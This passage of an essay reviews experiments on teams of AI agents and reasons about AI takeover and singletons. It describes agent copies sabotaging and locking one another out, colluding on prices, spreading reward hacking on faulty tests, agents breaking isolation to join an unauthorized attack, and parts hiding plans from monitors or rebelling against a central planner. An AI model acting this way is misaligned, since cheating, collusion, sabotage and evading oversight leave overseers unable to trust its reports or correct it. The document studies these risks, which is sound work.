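Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. Failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed 53 percent of the time on average and independent teams 63 percent, about 1.2 times as often. The growth of errors also did not predict performance once they accounted for other differences between the teams. A lead agent that checks the work seems to help, but by less than the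 error figures suggest.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a study in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched teams at much lower cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* measured the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that teams used to build applications. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more as coordination took more of their effort. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use teams where one agent would do better.

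Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task that suited a team better. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws, using a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about a third as many per token. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token when counting only the flaws inside those sections.

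Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The agents in the team had built their own tools, specialized in particular kinds of flaw and moved wherever they expected to find the most. This modestly supports letting agents make their own decisions, since the team searched many places that the people who assigned the separate searches had left out.

The same report describes a task poorly suited to teams. Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours to write an online fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. Agents using two older models often wrote conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents using two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by working on separate files. Only agents using the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, often worked on shared files and still got most of their changes into the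 game.

### One lead and 999 helpers

The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in the language Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem.

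*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. The new proof was one seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens. The second team used a different model and received 47 proved results from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. The second run does show that a thousand copies can complete a long project together.

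The developers made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. They gave the team 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof. The lead had to divide the problem and assign the pieces. The developers told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear, but otherwise left the agents to organize themselves. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. Each agent could decide how to prove its piece and write whatever it liked in its own copy of the project.

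An agent could not add to the shared version at its own discretion, because a grader checked every proof submitted there. Each agent also worked in a sandbox, a closed environment, without internet access. A second program checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor later reviewed what the team had done.

In this arrangement, the helpers are assigned objectives but have discretion over how to meet them. It has no prices or bidding, and it doesn't require the helpers to have goals of their own. The shared record was as important as the lead. In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a common map that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on.

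Delegating like this is unusually easy in mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is correct, so the lead doesn't have to trust the helper that wrote it. A planner has no such test for a mine controller's claim that the pumps are in good condition. Even in mathematics, Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended, so the agents in the first project checked one another's statements. In the second project, the developers supplied the 60 main statements themselves.

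### Scattered facts and identical choices

One of Anthropic's experiments resembles Hayek's problem without the conflicting interests. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that the group needed in order to choose correctly.

A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases, while groups using other models did so in 17 to 36 percent. The less capable groups did worse than the 50 percent expected by chance because they mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and agents with decisive information either didn't share it or deferred to the apparent consensus.

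These agents lost only because of how they communicated. A planner that can bring all the facts together in one mind should therefore do so if it has time. But Hayek's argument was about facts that don't fit in one agent's memory, and the facts in this experiment fit easily. The large improvement with Mythos 5 also suggests that groups of better agents may lose much less.

Another weakness of copies is that they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents began a project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by asking repeatedly, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Mehra and colleagues proved that planners may need random choices to stop many people from asking for the same good, and these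 agents had a similar problem in practice.

Similar thinking could also distort prices in an internal market. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents could message privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If a planner let its copies bid against one another for profit, the prices might reflect collusion instead of real costs.

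### Copies with conflicting assignments

Copies of a model with the same weights can still come into conflict if their assignments are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage one another's work and shut one another out of the system.

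The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. In most runs with the two oldest models, one agent excluded the others or the conflict never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had won by force. Agents that made peace often recognized that the others were also following instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to resolve the contradiction.

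These agents fought because each stuck to its assignment too faithfully, at the expense of the broader purpose its user presumably had. A planner could avoid this conflict by keeping its assignments compatible, but with a million controllers it would sometimes fail. It would then matter whether a controller treated a rival claim as an attack or as a sign that somebody had made a mistake.

An AI that serves people will constantly receive incompatible requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of simulated users who had to share resources such as a computing budget or the money for a food order. In all four settings, groups got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating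 priorities improved the results. These findings favor a common decision-maker for small groups with everyday tasks, though a study of simulated users can't show whether real people would accept its decisions.

### How cheating spread among copies

The most direct evidence on whether copies stay loyal comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance.

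Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program could not pass every test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions always forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time.

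Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their submissions. An automatic check marked a program as accepted if it passed all the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The comparison might exaggerate the effect because these records came from live teammates, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts the next one too, whatever the record contains. But in later experiments Vaid planted the records and varied only what agents saw. In one of these, adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. Exposure therefore does make agents more likely to cheat, although many cheated without it.

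So many probably cheated anyway because they had read in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading this statement, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated when Vaid removed it and left the record empty. The agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission, even though it came from a crude automatic check and their instructions explicitly forbade cheating.

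Catching a cheat did not fully undo this effect. When an AI reviewer read the programs, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. They could see in the record how to pass the faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated even after a warning.

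Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbors. On average, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid had also planted honest agents, and when these posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was 12 percent.

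Shulman proposed resetting copies regularly to prevent value drift, and one of Vaid's results supports this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time, so most of the effect disappeared.

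A model's behavior depends on its weights and on what it has just read. The copies had read different things, but their weights never changed, so this was not the kind of value drift that training can cause. To predict what a part will do, a planner would therefore have to test it alongside the agents it will work with, as well as alone.

Not every model copied accepted cheats. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models tested. But all 84 agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even when they could see an accepted cheat. In a small informal test, Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat or removed it. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude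 model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these differences may depend on the setting.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid had usually planted the first cheater. A case from July 2026 was far less artificial. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test had communicated with one another when they were supposed to work in isolation. Many joined an unauthorized attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents used one another's discoveries and might otherwise have failed. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. If so, these agents were pursuing a good score, as Vaid's were, and didn't need to be given a common ambition to act together.

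### Random errors and rival goals

An AI that does something harmful may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal consistently. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He asked one group of people to rank humans, animals, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence. These rankings were based on impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in things that do more.

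Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured incoherence in AI models by giving them the same question many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains in the average answer, while variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose two controllers are each meant to keep the water in a tank at a certain mark. The first always leaves it 3 centimeters too high. The second leaves it 3 centimeters too high half the time and 3 centimeters too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first controller's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second.

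Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of a model's size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger versions' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

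However, the random share of a model's error can rise even when both random error and bias fall. If a better model cuts squared bias from 8 to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, the random share rises from 20 to 33 percent. Bias on a science test usually means that the model has a fact wrong, which is little evidence about its goals. Such a test also wouldn't detect a part that pursued a rival goal only when nobody was checking. The models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

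A planner would need different remedies for random errors and wrong goals. Independent random errors average out, so a majority vote among copies can catch most of them. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors less random. But if all the copies have the wrong goal, a vote won't correct it.

Unlike a random error, a part with a rival goal can also respond to the planner's precautions, for example by behaving well during inspections. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently" from those that "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals. Random errors can still be disastrous, since a controller that opens the wrong floodgate once may flood a town. But a planner can limit that danger with backups and safety margins, as engineers do with machines that break.

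Vaid's experiments show that independent errors can turn into something like a consistent pattern. An agent working alone cheated only occasionally, but once a cheat had entered the record as accepted, nearly every agent that saw it cheated in the same way. A majority vote among those agents would have approved the cheat. So a planner can't assume that its parts' errors will cancel out if the parts learn from one another.

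### From these agents to a planner's parts

These experiments show that copies of one model don't automatically work well together, but they are much weaker evidence that no set of copies could. Vaid's agents sometimes cheated before seeing another agent cheat, so the shared record spread a fault they already had. The behavior of Claude Opus 5.5 in the same experiment suggests that different training might remove the fault. A superintelligence could also design its parts to work together, whereas developers have mostly trained today's models to follow one user's instructions.

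Some of the weaknesses are already shrinking. Groups of agents running Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, pooled their facts best, and copies of Mythos 5 made peace most often. But Anthropic found that more capable agents were not always more cooperative. In the experiment with conflicting assignments, its most capable models often shut the others out before negotiating, because they could do so quickly.

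Even if a planner had much better parts, they could still pick up bad habits from one another. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each model well behaved is not enough once agents share a world. The agents that searched for security flaws and the team that proved Fermat's theorem both benefited from seeing one another's work, but Vaid's agents picked up cheating the same way. A planner that cut its parts off from one another, or copied only from an approved original, would lose the useful discoveries along with the bad habits.

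The planner could instead admit only checked work to the shared record. Vaid recommends a version of this, in which the system accepts a program only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Checking works very well for proofs, where it is exact and takes little effort compared with finding the proof. For a new way of running a furnace, the planner might have to wait years to learn whether the method was really an improvement, and by then thousands of other controllers could have copied it.

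## What this means for one ruling power or many

The limits on planning might stop any one power from taking over the world, or they might break up a power that had already done so. These are separate claims because a power that is still growing has rivals who can exploit its mistakes, while a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top) has none.

### Scattered knowledge as a barrier to taking over

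*The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies Hayek's argument to companies that hope to build a single superintelligent system that controls everything. Drago and Laine describe a market as a superintelligent system made of people. These people want different things, so they go to different places and learn different facts. Even a brilliant company may not know that people on one street want a coffee shop. A central AI could collect such facts only by watching and listening to everyone. Drago and Laine expect people to resist this, as people resisted earlier planners.

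In a footnote, however, they concede that a power could take over the world without running it well, since many governments badly mismanage the territory they rule. Bad planning would stop a would-be ruler only if better-run rivals had time to overtake it.

A better-organized rival could take a long time to catch up with a centrally run power. Suppose the centrally run power starts out twice as large and grows by 9 percent a year, while the rival grows by 10 percent. The rival would need about 76 years to catch up. In an AI economy where the two grew by 90 and 100 percent a year, the rival would still need more than 13 years. If the centrally run power used this time to disarm its rivals, it would win despite its worse planning.

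A conqueror can rule without planning the economy. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* that ancient empires covered wide areas but stayed out of most activities as long as people paid tribute. An AI could likewise control the weapons and the chip factories and let markets run the rest. Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require total control, though Drago and Laine have in mind one that has it.

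Popular resistance may be a bigger obstacle than scattered knowledge, but AI would weaken it too. Earlier rulers depended on officials and soldiers, who could refuse to obey. Drago and Laine point out that a ruler with AIs and robots would not need a human bureaucracy. They propose training AI models on what individual people know, so that people remain useful and keep some power. This would help only while that knowledge was hard for a central AI to get in other ways.

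### Why large organizations stop growing

A company or state might also come to dominate by growing, without conquering anyone. Diseconomies of scale, the ways an organization becomes less efficient as it gets larger, have helped prevent this so far. Hanson cites four that the economist Oliver Williamson identified: employees lose sight of what their work is for, senior managers become less accountable, large firms offer weaker incentives, and information gets distorted as it passes through more layers of management.

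Hanson is puzzled that large firms don't avoid these problems by imitating small ones. He compares a dozen independent companies with a dozen divisions of a single company. Each division keeps its own accounts and pays its manager based on its results, and investors can buy stock that tracks that division alone. The chief executive intervenes only in the rare cases where coordinating the divisions would be profitable. This company should do about as well as the independent ones, but according to Hanson, profit data suggest that the largest firms would do better if they split up.

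Hanson thinks it more likely that chief executives don't want divisions to fully reproduce the conditions of separate firms than that divisions can't. An executive who left the divisions alone would have little to do and might deserve less pay than the division managers. An AI planner that didn't care about pay or status wouldn't have this reason to interfere. Most of the problems Williamson describes also depend on human motives or limits, so an AI would probably suffer much less from its own size.

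*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that a company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, would avoid nearly all the internal costs of people wanting different things. It could then grow much larger and profit from its size, for example by combining monopolies.

Suppose one company controls all the tin, which costs 2 a ton to mine, and another turns each ton of tin into a ton of solder at no further cost. At a price of *p*, buyers want 10 − *p* tons of solder. If the companies are separate, the tin company does best by charging 6. The solder company then adds its own markup and charges 8, so they sell 2 tons and make a total profit of 12. A merged company would charge 6 for solder, sell 4 tons and make 16, so both the owners and the buyers would be better off.

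The same post suggests that a country could nationalize all its productive resources, put one AI in charge and outcompete countries unwilling to do the same. The author sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. But this reasoning covers only the inefficiency caused by conflicting values, not by delay or missing information, and it assumes that the copies stay loyal.

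In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asks whether the first company to automate all its work would absorb the whole economy. A human chief executive cannot directly oversee Google's 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to its software and pass what they learned to a central version. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for that central version, because a single strategic decision might be worth billions. A company that could copy its best workers, or whole teams of them, would have little reason to pay another firm's markup.

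Patel doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable, and he is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Following Gwern, he argues that a firm's internal plans go wrong unless profits and losses correct them. This correction requires competitors. A giant whose plans went wrong quickly would lose customers before it could absorb the economy, but if they went wrong slowly, it might absorb every competitor first, leaving nobody to take its customers.

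Patel adds that shareholders would know almost nothing about the company compared with its AI managers. If the owners could no longer check what the managers were doing, the company's growth might put an AI in power instead of a person.

AI may also help firms stay small, since it can lower both of the costs that Coase compared, organizing an activity inside the firm and buying it from others. The business school IMD (2026) points out that AI agents can make buying cheaper by drafting contracts, finding suppliers, negotiating terms and monitoring deliveries. Suppose an activity costs a firm 10 to organize internally and 12 to buy, so the firm does it internally. If AI reduces these costs to 5 and 4, the firm will start buying it. The effect of AI on the size of firms therefore depends on which cost falls faster.

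### The forecast of larger firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They cite US trends that began before modern AI. The four largest retailers made less than 15 percent of retail sales in the 1970s and make over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. The ten most valuable companies account for about 38 percent of the stock market, twice their share in 2010.

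Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more than others, mainly in sales rather than number of employees. This fits the idea that computers let a headquarters manage more activity, but doesn't prove it, since growing firms can also afford more computers.

National concentration figures can exaggerate how much competition has declined. Suppose each of 100 towns has four independent stores of equal size, and the same four chains replace them everywhere. The national share of the four largest retailers rises from 1 to 100 percent, but every town still has four competing stores. One study that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to chains expanding into new places, as in this example. Four headquarters in the example now make decisions that 400 owners used to make, so the rise in national concentration is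 better evidence that decisions have become centralized than that any company is close to a monopoly.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They expect local decisions to remain valuable in turbulent times, when quick reactions matter most, and cite evidence that smaller companies have done better after recessions. They also note that laws on mergers, data and competition can keep firms apart even when combining them would be more efficient. Such laws may do more than the knowledge problem to stop one firm from taking over, but they depend on governments stronger than the firm. They would do little to prevent a government from putting the whole economy under its own AI.

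### A ruler without rivals

Bad planning is much less dangerous to a singleton, a power that already rules the world. Bostrom writes that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and the example of richer societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this can happen to a singleton, because there are no other states.

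A badly run singleton might not be poorer than a world of rival powers. If each rival spent 30 percent of its output on weapons, it would have 70 of every 100 units left for other uses. A singleton that spent 5 percent on policing would have 95 left. It could waste a quarter of that through bad planning and still have about 71.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve four problems that a world of independent powers perhaps could not. One is arms races. Another is a race to settle space, in which the settlers use up the universe's resources in their hurry to get ahead of one another. A singleton could also prevent one group from using a technological lead to seize enormous resources. Finally, it could change which traits help beings or societies spread, to stop evolution from gradually producing ones that nobody would have wanted.

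Bostrom expects a singleton to form eventually, a view he calls the singleton hypothesis, partly because of a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international institutions. This is weak evidence, since the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945 as empires broke up. His argument from technology is more persuasive. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could prevent others from catching up, and better surveillance, reliable lie detection or mind control could then protect it from challengers inside its own domain. Bostrom suggests that such a singleton might last forever.

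He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by maintaining an "internal ecology" of different societies that could compare results and learn from one another. This would restore some of the pressure that rival states put on each other today. Like an internal market, such an ecology lasts only as long as the singleton tolerates societies that outperform its own plans, and a bad singleton has no reason to set one up.

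### When a delegate becomes a separate power

Even if inefficiency won't break up a singleton, its own parts might. The controller of the tin mine could become a separate power only if its goals had changed, since otherwise it would have no reason to break away. It would also need its own resources, such as a power plant and a factory for spare parts, so that the center couldn't stop it by cutting off supplies. The center would have to be slow to notice or respond, and the controller would have to be able to defend itself once the response came.

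A controller whose goals have changed but that lacks the other advantages can sabotage the center's plans, but the center can replace it. A loyal controller is not a threat even if it has all the other advantages. Bostrom allows that separate individuals and cultures can form a singleton if they share the same basic values. A self-sufficient settlement that still shared the planner's goals could therefore remain part of the singleton even if nobody could force it to obey.

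How the planner delegates affects whether these conditions are met. A controller that only runs the pumps meets none of them. But if the planner leaves each region alone in return for tribute, as ancient empires did, every region has its own resources and little supervision. Ruling by tribute requires less knowledge at the center than any other method, but it also makes it easiest for regions to break away.

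Distance gives rebels time to prepare. Suppose a rebellious settlement doubles its forces every month, and the planner immediately sends a force 100 times as strong as the settlement's were at the start. On Earth, the planner's force arrives within a day, when the settlement's forces have grown by only about 2 percent. If the settlement is on Mars and the journey takes eight months, its forces have grown 256-fold and are more than twice as strong as the force the planner sent. This assumes that the stronger side wins. If a cheap weapon could destroy a settlement from afar, distance would protect the settlement much less, but the planner's own center would be just as vulnerable to such a weapon.

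On one planet, a single rebellious part has little chance because the planner can cut its electricity almost at once. A breakup would probably require many parts to turn against the center together, or the monitors to join the rebellion. Copies that learn from one another might well change together, and encryption could help them hide their plans. Bostrom mentions that cryptography could also make a centrally controlled singleton harder to create.

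A planner that ruled the solar system could keep Mars dependent, for example by making all of Mars's computer chips on Earth, but a lost shipment might then bring Martian industry to a halt. The planner could instead station a loyal force on Mars in advance. That force would also be a distant, well-armed delegate, so stationing it there would help only if Shulman's tests and resets kept a small garrison more loyal than a whole settlement.

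Neither method works well between stars. News from the nearest star takes 4.2 years to arrive, and a ship sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to get there. In those 46 years, a settlement that doubled its strength only once every five years would grow about 600-fold. Only shared goals are likely to hold such settlements together. A planner that doubted it could prevent value drift for that long might leave the stars alone and give up their resources. It could wait because it would have no rivals to claim them first.

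### Bounded services and economies of agents

Some researchers would prefer a future without any single AI in charge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes developing AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing until it did nearly everything at a superhuman level, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own or rewriting itself. Services could compete and check one another's work. Drexler argues that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems would be easy to prevent, but he accepts that the services could help people with bad intentions or help somebody build a dangerous agent.

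This proposal concerns how AI does its work and leaves open who controls the services. One government could own all of them, so dividing the work into bounded tasks might prevent an AI from ruling the world while still allowing a person to do so.

Google DeepMind published two papers in 2025 on what might happen if people instead deployed many independent agents that trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect an economy of AI agents to emerge by accident and be closely connected to the human one, so trouble in one could spread to the other very quickly. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in stock prices. They also cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals, so people with better assistants could keep getting ahead.

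Their main remedy for this inequality comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. Suppose one agent wins an hour on a fast computer for 70 credits and keeps 30, while another wins a data set for 40 and keeps 60. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if neither user would rather have what the other ended up with. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of the same computer, and that people without an agent would be left out.

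They think markets are often more practical than central control because combining so many people's preferences can be too much for any single coordinator. They also cite a study of traffic control in which a planner that directed most vehicles couldn't both satisfy individual drivers and withstand competition, so the best outcome for society required competing planners. That result depends on drivers having interests of their own, so we can infer little from it about an AI that owns every car.

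Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They expect such networks partly because knowledge is dispersed and partly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks. A better program for assigning tasks to the agents might suddenly make the network much more capable.

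Tests of individual agents might not detect a group's shift to large-scale organization. In the model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better coordination alone can push a group across the threshold for this shift, with no change in any agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that every agent in such a group could pass an alignment audit while nobody audited what the agents could do together.

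Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think that many agents may be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's thoughts. They propose linking every agent to a legal owner and requiring the agent to deposit money, which it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic controls would slow or stop trading when something unusual happened. Some triggers would have to be secret, because agents would learn to stay just below any limit they knew about.

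This seems reasonable for agents that deal openly with one another, but less so for agents that match prices without exchanging messages, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did.

Someone also has to keep the register of agents and be able to stop their trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of people, or the network itself, could capture these controls and use them against everyone else. An institution with the power to stop every agent would be the highest authority in their economy. If it were the only such institution in the world, it would be close to a singleton, unless some agents, or the states behind them, could refuse its orders.

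### Four ways to arrange power

The table compares four arrangements by what would be most likely to end them and by the main danger they pose to people.

| Arrangement | Most likely cause of its end | Main danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| One tightly run system | An error or attack at the center | A bad goal or mistake affects everyone at once |
| One ruler with loyal delegates | Slow changes in the delegates' goals | A bad ruler governs competently and for a long time |
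| One ruler over parts with their own goals | Parts gain resources and stop obeying | Parts exploit people wherever the ruler doesn't intervene |
| Several powers | One power gains a decisive lead | Arms races, and wars in which people have no say |

A ruler with loyal delegates is probably the most stable arrangement, because local failures stay local and the delegates can keep working if they lose contact with the center. Loyal, capable delegates are a great advantage if the ruler wants people to flourish. But if it doesn't, a stable arrangement can be terrible for people, because every improvement in its planning makes the ruler harder to escape. They would be safer under a system run tightly from the center, because it might break down.

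A ruler over parts with their own goals offers people more variety. Bostrom's good singleton with many different societies would be an example, and so would a well-regulated economy of agents. People could leave a part that treated them badly if the ruler protected their right to leave. However, parts strong enough to resist the ruler when it mistreated people could also resist when it tried to protect them.

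Several powers can limit one another's abuses, as states sometimes do today, but they can also destroy far more than any of them intends. This arrangement may be the least stable of the four if AI lets a small lead grow quickly, but a balance could last much longer if each power could still do unacceptable damage to any attacker.

### Whether disagreement would protect people

Suppose an AI with bad goals has taken over, and its parts then begin to disagree. This might benefit people, because they need very little compared with what a whole planet or solar system can produce. A single part that cared about them could probably spare enough to keep them alive, and the others might lose less by allowing this than by fighting over it. If each of 20 parts had an independent 5 percent chance of caring that much, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did, compared with 5 percent for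 a completely unified system. But the chances would not be independent for parts descended from one program, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous parts. If each of the 20 parts had an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to use a weapon that would kill everyone, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one was willing. Parts that agree about nothing else may still agree that people take up land and electricity the parts could use. And if one part cares about people, another can win concessions from it by threatening to harm them.

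Disagreement among the parts is much more likely to help people before a takeover. As long as people can still shut the system down, a part that objects to its plans can warn them, and they can reward it by letting it keep running. Drexler's proposal to have services check one another relies on people being able to act on what the checks reveal. After a takeover, a warning would be of little use because people could no longer shut anything down, and they would have almost nothing to offer the parts in exchange for protection. Unless one of the parts happened to value people, a conflict between the parts would probably only add the dangers of war to those of living under a hostile ruler.
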